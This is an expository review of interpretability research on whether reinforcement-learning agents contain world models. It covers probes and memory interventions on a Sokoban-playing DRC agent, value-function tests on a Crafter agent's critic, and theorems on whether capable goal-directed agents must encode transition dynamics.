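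The full agent, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), uses a form of LSTM whose memory has the same shape as the board. In each layer, every square has its own 32 memory numbers. The same small set of weights updates every square, using that square's numbers and those of its eight neighbours. A pooled summary of the whole board also lets distant squares affect each other.

The most studied version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, making nine layer updates in total. Each pass through the three layers is called a tick. A final network turns the result into action probabilities and a critic's estimate of future reward.

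Guez and colleagues trained the agent with Impala, the same policy-gradient algorithm used to train the bandit players. The training never compares a predicted board with the real one.

After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of new levels. It had trained only on levels with four boxes, but with seven boxes its performance fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for a version with one layer and one tick. It also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers gave it extra time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start. An ordinary LSTM, whose memory isn't laid out as a grid, didn't improve with extra time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that a DRC agent also learns to pace itself, often pausing before it acts.

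Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, and their agent behaves like a planner. But extra time could also help a network that uses heuristics and needs several rounds of computation to reach an answer. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at what the network computes during the pause.

### Probes for future pushes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a DRC agent with three layers and three ticks. They say an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

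For every square of the board, the researchers asked from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. The researchers found the correct answers by letting the agent finish the level.

The probes were linear and had only 160 weights. To answer a question about a square, a probe received just the 32 memory numbers that one layer holds for that square. As a baseline, similar probes received the contents of the board instead. Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, Bush and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, and averaged it over the five answers. A perfect probe scores 1. Averaging their published figures for the middle layer gives:

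| What the probe receives | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3-by-3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Memory for one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Memory for a 3-by-3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat, because a single square of the board rarely shows where a distant box will go. The patch baseline is a fairer comparison, and a probe on the network's memory for one square still does much better. The network has therefore gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored what it computed in the memory for the relevant square. Probes did worse on early versions of the agent and improved as training went on, so the network's architecture alone doesn't explain the result.

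At each step, the agent only has to choose its next move. Information about which way it will push a box many steps later is useful at that point only if it helps the agent choose that move. Finding these later pushes in the agent's memory is evidence of a plan, but it doesn't show how the network produced them or whether the agent follows them.

### How a plan forms

Bush and colleagues used the probes to draw the predicted routes after each tick. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and the two often met. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. Several routes could grow during the same tick.

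The routes also changed when they couldn't work. In one level, the first route took a box down into a corridor towards the nearest target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the probes showed a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and then one route switched to a different target.

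When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the agent changed its plan to go around it. The agent adapted less reliably when they removed a wall to open a shorter route. In two of their five examples, it kept to its old plan.

These are selected examples, mostly from levels built to make the plans easy to see. Two measurements support them. When the agent stood still for five steps (15 ticks), the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what it went on to do. The second measurement used 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths, and in every level, pushing the nearest box onto its target would block the corridor. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was two squares long, two when it was ten squares long, and three when it was fourteen. A search that works backward from the end of the corridor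 should take longer when the corridor is longer, whereas a fixed rule such as "don't block corridors" doesn't obviously explain the delay.

### Writing a different plan into memory

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them. Each answer that a probe can give has its own list of 32 weights, $w_k$. Adding this list to the memory $g_{x,y}$ of a square pushes the network towards that answer for that square:

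$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They wrote "never" on the squares of the short route and, at the start of the long route, wrote the direction that leads along it. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In one set of 200 levels, the agent itself had to take the long route, and in another set it had to push a box along that route. As a control, they added the weights of untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

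| Success rate | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Control | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box takes the long route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Control | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random changes to these squares also sometimes diverted the agent, with results that varied widely between untrained probes, but the trained probes' weights worked much better. The researchers marked only the beginning of the long route, so the agent had to complete the rest itself, and the plans decoded afterwards usually showed the new route.

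Another intervention gives more evidence about what the agent knows of the game. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels in which the agent always blocked a corridor unless it had extra time to compute. They edited the network's memory for the target at the corridor's mouth to represent the agent stepping onto that square, but added nothing about the box beside it. When they made this edit in the middle layer, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. The network therefore seems to use one of the rules of Sokoban, that a box on a square would obstruct the agent's path.

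### Which weights encode a push

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines how the weights of a DRC agent build these plans. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 memory numbers for every square of the board. Each of the 32 belongs to a different channel, a grid of numbers covering the whole board, so the network has 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them all and found that many have a simple meaning. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong activation on a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square. They identified 20 channels for box movements, 10 for agent movements and 29 that combine several directions.

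They then erased what these 59 plan channels had stored from the previous step, so the network had to recompute it from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 of the 59 plan channels, chosen at random, which reduced it by 41.3%.

Changing the box-movement channels made the agent choose a different action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% when using an earlier box-movement probe. For agent movements, the channels worked 53.2% of the time and the probe 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

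The rule for moving a box appears in the weights that connect the channels. These weights form small 3-by-3 grids called kernels, which determine how a square and its neighbours affect that square at the next round of updating. Let $r(x,y)$ be the activation of a "box right" channel in column $x$ and row $y$. Let $w(x,y)$ be 1 if the square is a wall and 0 otherwise. In a much simplified form, the update is

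$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = S\big(a\,r(x-1,y) + b\,r(x+1,y) - c\,w(x,y)\big),$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive weights and $S$ is a function that keeps the result within limits.

If the plan pushes a box right from column 3, the box will then be in column 4, and the weight $a$ activates "right" there as the next step of the route. The weight $b$ extends the route backward from a target. If the plan pushes a box right from column 6, the box has to reach column 6 first, so $b$ activates "right" in column 5. In a "down" channel, the corresponding weights connect each square to those above and below it. The position of these weights in the kernel therefore encodes how each push moves a box.

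Other kernels make routes turn, for instance by activating "down" on the square that a box reaches after a push to the right. Their weights are smaller, so routes tend to continue straight until something stops them. Another connection copies the "box down" pushes into an "agent down" channel, shifted up one square to where the agent has to stand to push the box.

The same mechanism removes bad routes. At a wall, the activation becomes negative, and the kernels carry the negative value back along the route, which weakens it and leaves room for an alternative. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values near a wall positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, they made negative activations positive where a neighbouring part of a plan had been about to fade. This preserved that part 85.1% of the time in channels for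 distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent ones.

When several directions are active on one square, they suppress each other, and usually only the strongest stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between two directions in one level, both routes stayed active.

Their account also led to a fix for one of the agent's failures. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and it failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because activations faded along long routes. Multiplying the relevant recurrent weights by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25 by 25.

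The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. But they couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels or explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan for no apparent reason.

These findings support Branwen's claim that model-free training can produce a network that runs something like a model-based algorithm. They also fit part of Turner's position. Training penalised every step, but the plan activations don't appear to represent route length. Taufeeque and colleagues placed two partial routes in the agent's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. It normally chooses shorter routes because they are completed sooner. The reward led to a procedure that usually finds short routes,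 without the plan having to represent the step penalty.

### How much of the dynamics a plan needs

Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent has an "implicit" model of its environment that is good enough to predict the relevant consequences of its actions. Taufeeque and colleagues make a narrower claim, which fits the evidence better, that they have found some components of a transition model.

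A plan for a new level can't work without some knowledge of the dynamics, because each push has to start where the last one left the box and the route has to avoid walls. The DRC agent's weights contain this knowledge, and the agent applies it to levels it has never seen. The knowledge includes the effects of moves, which a map of a house does not. That a planning agent has such knowledge is partly a matter of definition, because Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it predicts consequences. It is still unclear how many consequences the DRC agent predicts.

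A push to the right can be a bad move for different reasons. On one board, a wall to the right of the box blocks the push. On another, the push moves the box into an empty corner, where it gets stuck. An accurate predictor must give a different next board in each case. A planner only has to avoid the push, and a negative activation in the "box right" channel would be enough for both. Other parts of the network might distinguish the two cases, but the agent can play well even if none does.

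Training on reward does little to teach the agent the exact results of moves that it always rejects. A route planner could therefore have gaps like those in Freeman and colleagues' grid-world model, which was accurate for only two directions of movement. The decoded plans wouldn't reveal these gaps, because they mostly show moves that the agent intends to make.

The DRC agent also doesn't need to predict the whole board. It sees the real board after every move, and the new observation removes any completed step from the plan. The kernels extend routes for several boxes at once without producing the full board state after each push. They also temporarily build routes that the rules forbid.

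For these reasons, the findings don't show that the agent has a transition model with bounded error, as Richens and colleagues define it. Such a model would have to predict the next board for every legal position and every move, including bad moves. A direct test would place the agent in positions it normally avoids, choose a move it would reject, and train a probe to predict the resulting board from the agent's activations. This probe would have to outperform one given only the current board and the move, because Sokoban's rules are simple enough for a modest network to learn without the agent's activations.

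### Does the grid-shaped network supply the plan?

The design of the DRC agent makes this kind of plan easy to learn. Its memory has a place for every square, and the same weights connect neighbouring squares across the whole board. Because a push moves a box to a neighbouring square by the same rule everywhere, the network can represent its effect with a few weights. The network's repeated ticks are well suited to extending a route step by step.

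Guez and colleagues compared several networks on ordinary levels, which shows how much the design matters:

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC, three layers and three ticks | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep convolutional network | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |
| LSTM without a grid-shaped memory | 5% | 74% |

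The LSTM without a grid also had three layers and three ticks, so repeated computation alone isn't enough. Arranging the memory as a grid made learning much faster and improved the final result. But a network with a structure suited to planning can still do poorly. The value iteration network, which imitates a standard planning calculation, solved the fewest levels in this table.

The grid also doesn't determine what the network stores in it. The network had to learn the weights that shift a route by one square, the negative signals at walls and the competition between directions. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, the competition developed within the first 19 million of two billion training steps. This early appearance suggests that the design makes such a solution easy to find.

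An agent without a grid-shaped memory might solve Sokoban levels without a plan, or its plan might take a form that these probes can't decode, much as the output of Freeman and colleagues' fully connected filler was unrecognisable.

Evidence from other designs is limited. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in DRC agents with one or nine ticks, in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, though they call the probing results for Pac-Man preliminary. A ResNet has no memory between moves, so planning doesn't seem to depend on recurrence. But like the DRC, the ResNet processes the board as a grid, and Pac-Man is also played on a grid. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an environment that doesn't match its network so closely.

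## Game rules in the value estimates of a Crafter agent

The Sokoban probes read the network that chooses the moves. PPO also trains a critic, which is another natural place to look for a world model because it estimates future reward. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) tested the critic of an agent that plays the survival game Crafter, and concluded that the critic had formed a model of the game. The critic's estimates do follow several of the game's rules, but they could do so even if the critic couldn't predict the next state.

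### The game and the agent

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player explores a grid of 64 by 64 squares with grassland, lakes, mountains and caves, and the game generates a new world for every episode. The player can see only four squares to each side and three above and below. The player has to eat, drink, sleep and survive attacks by zombies and skeletons.

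*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter with 22 achievements, such as drinking water, placing a table and collecting a diamond. The player earns a reward of 1 for completing an achievement, but only the first time in each episode. The player also loses 0.1 reward for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each point recovered, up to a maximum health of nine.

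Some achievements require others. Collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which the player makes from wood, coal and iron beside a table and a furnace. Collecting iron requires a stone pickaxe, placing a furnace requires stone, and collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe.

Naderi and colleagues used the rewrite of the game from *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), which runs about 250 times faster than the original. Instead of an image, their agent receives 1,345 numbers that describe the visible squares and the player's inventory and levels of health, food, water and energy. It has no memory. They trained it with PPO and tested its critic after 10 billion steps. In 10,000 new episodes, the agent completed most achievements nearly every time, but it collected a diamond in only 35% of episodes and ate a ripe plant in about a fifth.

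### Changing one thing in a state

The method has four steps:

1. Take a state from a recorded episode.
2. Make copies of it and change one thing in each, such as whether the pickaxe is in the inventory.
3. Run the critic on every version, with its weights frozen.
4. Check whether the estimates come out in the order that the game's rules imply.

The score is the share of states in which the whole order is right. Because the researchers change the input themselves, any difference between the estimates must come from the item they changed.

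The player earns a reward of 1 for mining its first diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. If the critic had learned this rule, adding a diamond should raise its value estimate mainly when the player has the pickaxe, but if it had learned only that diamonds tend to come before reward, adding one would raise the estimate either way. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states from just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the pickaxe and with and without the diamond. To remove diamonds, they replaced every visible one with stone. They left out 21 states in which the player carried enough material to make another pickaxe, since making one could earn its own reward.

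The version with both diamond and pickaxe had the highest estimate in 95.61% of states. A critic that ranked the four versions at random would get 25%. These are the results of all the tests:

| Expected order | Cases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe is highest of four versions | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe is highest of four versions | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Ripe plant is above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% |
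| Visible water adds most when health and water level are low | 9,473 | 82.25% |
| Visible cow adds most when health and food level are low | 9,692 | 83.24% |
| A late inventory lowers the estimate | 10,000 | 89.1% |

### What the scores measure

A critic can pass the diamond test even if it values a diamond equally with and without an iron pickaxe, which is the mistake the test should catch. For example, a critic might start from 0.2, add 0.6 for a visible diamond and add 0.1 for an iron pickaxe. Its estimates would be 0.9 with both, 0.8 with only the diamond, 0.3 with only the pickaxe and 0.2 with neither. It would pass because the estimate with both is the highest, even though the diamond adds 0.6 in either case. A stricter test would measure whether the diamond adds more to the estimate with the pickaxe than without it.

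The second figure shouldn't be zero, because a player without a pickaxe may be able to make one and come back for the diamond. The agent's training discounts reward by 1% per step, so a diamond that it will collect in 60 steps is worth about 0.55 now.

Other results make it less likely that the critic simply adds values together. Extra items usually lower its estimates, so if the iron pickaxe raises them in front of a diamond, the diamond is probably the reason. But Naderi and colleagues observed this drop mostly with early tools or whole inventories, not with the iron pickaxe alone.

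Another problem is that every state comes from a moment when the agent was about to succeed, so the unaltered version should always get the higher estimate. The altered versions are unusual, since players don't normally reach a diamond and then lose their pickaxe. The critic might give them lower estimates partly because they are unfamiliar. Changing something irrelevant in the same states, and checking how often the estimate falls, would show how much unfamiliarity matters.

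The water and food tests have the lowest scores but are better evidence that the critic combines facts. For water, the researchers made eight versions of each state, with health at 2 or 9, the player's water level at 0 or 9, and water visible or not. They then calculated how much visible water adds to the estimate,

$$\Delta(h, r) = V(h, r, \text{water}) - V(h, r, \text{no water}),$$

where $h$ is health and $r$ is the water level. A state passes only if $\Delta(2,0)$ is positive and larger than the other three differences. A critic that simply added up separate bonuses would fail, because its $\Delta$ would be the same in all four cases. Water added more to the estimate of a thirsty player than to that of a well-watered one in 98.47% of states where health was low. Most failures came from the comparison between low and full health.

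By contrast, the ripe-plant test doesn't require the critic to combine information. When the researchers changed the plant on one square from ripe to unripe, the critic's value estimate fell by an average of 0.65. A critic that had learned only that ripe plants tend to come before reward would do just as well on this test.

The inventory result concerns how much reward is left. The critic has no memory, so it can't count the achievements that the agent has completed, but the inventory shows many of them. A player carrying an iron sword, for example, has already earned the reward for making it. For each episode, Naderi and colleagues took a state from 20% of the way through and another from 80%, and swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of episodes, the critic's estimate was lower with the late inventory than with the early one in both surroundings.

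This shortcut can hide a rule that the agent has mastered. Naderi and colleagues report that when stone is in view, the critic usually gives a lower estimate to a player with a wooden pickaxe than to one without, although only the player with the pickaxe can mine the stone. The agent collected stone in every evaluation episode recorded at this stage of training. The lower estimate may well be correct, because a player without a pickaxe can apparently still earn the reward for making one. The ranking tests measure expected reward, so they detect a rule only when it changes that reward enough.

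The researchers also repeated the tests on earlier versions of the critic. The scores rose as the agent began to succeed at each achievement. One would expect this timing if the critic learns each combination from the rewards that follow it, but a critic learning the dynamics from the same experience could show it too.

### Why most episodes ended in lava

The agent ended 69% of the test episodes by walking into lava. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the reward. Once the agent has collected nearly everything, little can happen except losing health and perhaps regaining it. Losing a point now and recovering it ten steps later is worth $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about −0.01. Starving from full health brings a total penalty of 0.9 before discounting, while walking into lava brings no penalty.

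This seems to be a quirk of the rewritten game. Hafner lists lava as one of the ways a player's health reaches zero, but the documentation of EnvPool, a library for running such environments, lists lava in the classic version as an ending separate from death.

Just before the agent stepped into lava, its food, water or energy was at two or below in 99.2% of cases, and the critic's value estimate was negative in 71.84%. Naderi and colleagues then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, including by lava. This agent did not end its episodes by stepping into lava, and it collected more diamonds and ate more plants than the first.

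The penalty alone doesn't prove the explanation, since a careless agent would also learn from it to keep away from lava. The low supplies of food or water are better evidence, because accidents should happen at any supply level. We can't tell how much better without knowing how often supplies are that low in general.

Even if the explanation is right, the agent could behave this way without predicting what lava does. Suppose the critic's estimate for the current state is −0.2. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no further reward, so the return is 0.2 higher than the estimate, and PPO makes the action more likely in similar states. Repeating this update is enough to produce an agent that walks into lava when its supplies run low.

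### Two worlds with the same values

Naderi and colleagues argue that a critic has to develop an implicit world model to be effective. The argument has some merit, because the value of a state is the reward that will follow from it, and that reward depends on the game's dynamics. Every episode has a new map, so the critic can't have memorised which places lead to reward. An estimate that rises for water when the player is thirsty and weak reflects consequences of the game's rules.

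But a value compresses those consequences into one number, and different dynamics can produce the same number. Consider a world with two states, A and B, and two buttons, red and blue. Each step spent in A pays 0 and each step spent in B pays 1. In B, both buttons leave the agent where it is. In A, the red button moves it to B. The agent always presses red, and future reward loses 10% of its value per step. The values are then

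$$V(B) = 1 + 0.9\,V(B) = 10, \qquad V(A) = 0 + 0.9\,V(B) = 9.$$

Nothing so far determines what the blue button does in A. It could leave the agent in A or move it to B. In both versions of the world, always pressing red is optimal and a perfect critic gives values of 9 and 10. Every ranking test would therefore have the same result in both, even though the correct prediction of what pressing blue does in A would differ.

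The problem remains even though PPO policies normally keep some chance of trying each action. Suppose the agent presses each of two buttons half the time, and only one of them leads from A to B. Then $V(A)$ is about 8.2 whichever button it is, because the critic estimates an average over the agent's actions. The dynamics of this small world have four probabilities, one for each state and button, but the critic gives only two values, one for each state.

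CartPole is an extreme case. If a policy never drops the pole, every state it visits has the same value, apart from the effect of the time limit, so a perfect critic would contain no information about the cart, the pole or gravity.

This is a known problem in model-based reinforcement learning, where it can also be an advantage. Grimm (2020) argued in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with limited capacity should learn a model that is useful for estimating values, even if the model is simpler than the world. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) studied the set of all models that give a policy the same values as the real environment. In general, many different models match the values of every possible policy under the given reward. Planning with any of these models produces an optimal policy, but they can be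 wrong about anything that doesn't affect reward. In Crafter, that might include where a cow wanders while the player is well fed.

Critics that estimate a separate value for each action are an important exception. In the two-button world, if the agent always presses red afterwards, pressing blue once in A is worth 8.1 if it leaves the agent there and 9 if it leads to B, so such a critic would reveal the difference. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove that in a deterministic world with finitely many states, exact action values determine the dynamics for almost any single reward function, provided one also knows the reward and the policy.

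"Almost any" leaves out many rewards that people use. Letcher and colleagues give the example of a maze where the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal. All squares at the same distance from the goal have the same value, so you can't always tell from the values which square a move leads to. Crafter's rewards are similarly sparse, and its creatures move at random. For worlds with random transitions and four or more states, Letcher and colleagues show that action values for one reward are not enough in general to recover the transition rules, even with the values of every policy at every discount rate, though values for many rewards can be enough. But their results assume that the agent sees the full state and learns action values, and the PPO agent in Crafter does neither.

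### A test that could decide

The critic also doesn't choose actions, so a rule found in its estimates may be missing from the policy. The simplest check is to give the policy the same altered states and see whether it still tries to mine the diamond without the pickaxe.

Finding out whether the critic encodes the game's dynamics or only their effect on reward would require training a probe to predict the next state from the critic's hidden activations, like the probe suggested for the Sokoban agent. It would have to outperform both the same kind of probe on an untrained critic and one on the raw observation and action.

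The most informative predictions would be about changes that hardly affect reward, such as what kind of square remains after the player mines a diamond, or what happens to a table when the player tries to mine it. If training improved the probe's predictions only for changes that affect reward substantially, the critic would be a good summary of what earns reward in Crafter. If training also improved predictions about changes that hardly affect reward, Naderi and colleagues would have much stronger grounds for calling the critic a world model.

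## Proofs that agents with many goals must contain a model

Worlds with different dynamics can give a critic exactly the same values under a single reward. Adding goals should rule out more of these worlds, because each goal depends on different facts about the world. Several researchers have tried to use this idea to prove that capable agents must contain a world model. Such a proof would apply to every agent that met its conditions, however its network worked, without anyone having to search the activations first.

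The oldest theorem of this kind, from 1970, concerns a single task, and it proves much less than its title suggests.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, argued that any good controller has to model what it controls. They concluded that a brain that keeps an animal alive efficiently must learn by forming a model of its environment.

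In their setup, the state of a system and the action of a regulator together determine an outcome $Z$. They call regulation successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, and they measure the variation by its entropy,

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another, and that overall the two outcomes occur 60% and 40% of the time. The entropy of the outcomes is then 0.97 bits. If the regulator changed its choices in that state until the split was 70% to 30%, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, so 0.97 bits wasn't the minimum. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy, and it then always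 does the same thing in the same state. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model of the system because its actions are a function of the system's states.

That is a very weak sense of "model". A regulator that has to keep the brightness of a room constant by opening or closing a shutter could always close it, leaving the room equally dark in all weather. The entropy is then zero, and the regulator could hardly be simpler. Its action is a constant function of the weather, so by this definition it is a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *General agents contain world models*. A deterministic policy may assign the same action to every state, so they don't accept such a policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

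Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator observe the system's state directly, so the regulator doesn't need to reconstruct it. The CartPole rule that pushes right whenever $4\psi + \dot\psi$ is positive would count as a model of the cart and pole because its push depends on the state. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, extends the complaint to the internal model principle, which people also cite as proof that agents need models. He argues that both results define an internal model so loosely that the definition covers systems that don't use one.

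Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that artificial life research has also produced many apparent counterexamples, systems that perform tasks with no obvious model. Their version of the theorem concerns how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates successfully.

### A memory that has to serve many tasks

Wentworth also repairs the theorem by giving the regulator its information in two parts. The regulator first receives some data about the system and stores a summary of it. Later it learns which task it faces and must choose an action using only the summary and the task. Wentworth proves that the summary must be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's states, given the data. The proof assumes that the regulator acts optimally and stores no more than it needs to do so. It also assumes that the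 tasks are varied enough that, for any two different distributions, the best action differs on at least one task.

For example, a player uses noisy sensors to watch a cart respond to a few pushes, then writes a note about its mass. If the only possible task is an even-odds bet on whether the cart weighs more than 2 kg, the note can be a single word. If the task can be a bet at any odds on any range of masses, the note has to contain the probability of every mass.

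The theorem no longer applies to a shutter that is always closed, but its conditions are hard to meet because PPO doesn't normally penalise a network for storing more than it needs, and trained agents are rarely optimal. The summary also describes only the system's state, which can include a hidden mass, and not the rule for how that state changes.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Richens and colleagues prove something about the transition rule itself, and they don't need the condition about storage. They consider an agent that receives a goal as input, along with the history of states and actions, and then picks an action. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

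- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent observes the state completely.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
- There are at least two actions, and the agent's choice between them is deterministic.
- For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

A goal's depth is the number of subgoals the agent has to achieve in sequence. A subgoal can be to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer. The agent's failure rate is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time, this agent achieves it at least 72% of the time.

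Under these assumptions, the policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P(s'\mid s,a) - P(s'\mid s,a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(1-P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

$P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If that probability is 0.3 and the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth 101, the estimate is within 0.07 of the true value. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives about the same accuracy if it can handle goals of depth 1,001. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about that transition. If a transition always or never happens, the bound is zero and the estimate is exact.

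The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Take a delivery robot on a slippery floor. When it drives forward from the loading bay, it slides into the corridor with probability 0.3. An experimenter who doesn't know this number sets the following goal: either turn left first, and then slide into the corridor on at most $k$ of ten attempts, or turn right first, and then slide on more than $k$ of ten. The robot can always get back to the bay for another attempt, so its success depends only on how often it slides. A good agent starts with the turn that belongs to the likelier result:

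| $k$ | At most $k$ slides in ten | More than $k$ slides in ten | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |

The experimenter tries each $k$ and notes where the robot changes from right to left. Here it changes at 3, so the estimate is 3/10, or 0.3. (The published algorithm subtracts a half from the count, which matters less as the number of attempts grows.) A perfect agent changes at 3 only if the true probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot could change at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, and deeper goals narrow the range.

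The experimenter needs only the robot's first action for each goal, so the robot never has to carry the goals out. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. The algorithm is the same for every agent, and its main advantage over a probe is that it involves no training. Richens and colleagues point out that researchers fit a probe to one agent in one environment, which can leave it unclear whether the model is in the agent or in the probe.

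### Goals that nearly ask for the answer

The theorem is less surprising given the goals it uses. To choose well between "at most three slides" and "more than three", the robot has to know whether it is likely to slide more than three times in ten, which is close to what the experimenter wants to find out. Few developers train agents on goals like these, where "at most three of ten" covers 176 orders of slides and non-slides and the alternative covers the other 848.

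Richens and colleagues stress that the proof uses only a small subset of the possible goals, about $d$ for each transition, where $d$ is the depth. But even a small environment has many transitions. Letcher and colleagues calculate that the agent has to be competent at $d n^2 m$ goals, where $n$ is now the number of states and $m$ is the number of actions. With 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 50, that is 100,000 goals.

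If the theorem's assumptions hold, any policy that can handle all these goals determines the environment's dynamics, even if the policy is a collection of heuristics. It therefore contains a model, although developers can train the agent without one. For such agents, the result conflicts with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

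The goals must be more than one step deep, because one-step goals don't constrain the transition probabilities. An agent that only has to reach one of a set of states at the next step needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. It would make the same choice whether two actions worked 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 49% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for all such goals places no limit on any single transition probability. Every policy would be optimal if all actions had the same effects, and the agent's choices can't rule this out.

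Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of their algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in each state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average failure rate within 4%. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked reasonably well.

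These agents were model-based, so the experiment tests the extraction method, not whether models emerge. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, while the algorithm had access only to the resulting policy. For the most experienced agents, the error levelled off at 0.031 however deep the goals were. Error in the agents' own estimates would account for this. Ten thousand steps give roughly 100 tries of each action in each state, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average. The algorithm therefore seems to have recovered nearly all the information the agents had learned about the transition probabilities.

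### Implied by the policy, but not necessarily used

Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model. They make no claim that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else, or about what the agent "knows" in a deeper sense. Even a lookup table with the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem. The method can also miss a model, because an agent that knows the dynamics well but plans badly may fail at the goals, and then the method can't recover what it knows from its choices.

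The theorem assumes a deterministic policy, but policy-gradient agents usually sample their actions from the policy's probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such policies, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because the delivery robot could choose its first turn by flipping a coin and succeed half the time, whatever the floor was like. The best possible success rate is at most 100%, so the robot would always reach at least half of it without knowing anything about the floor.

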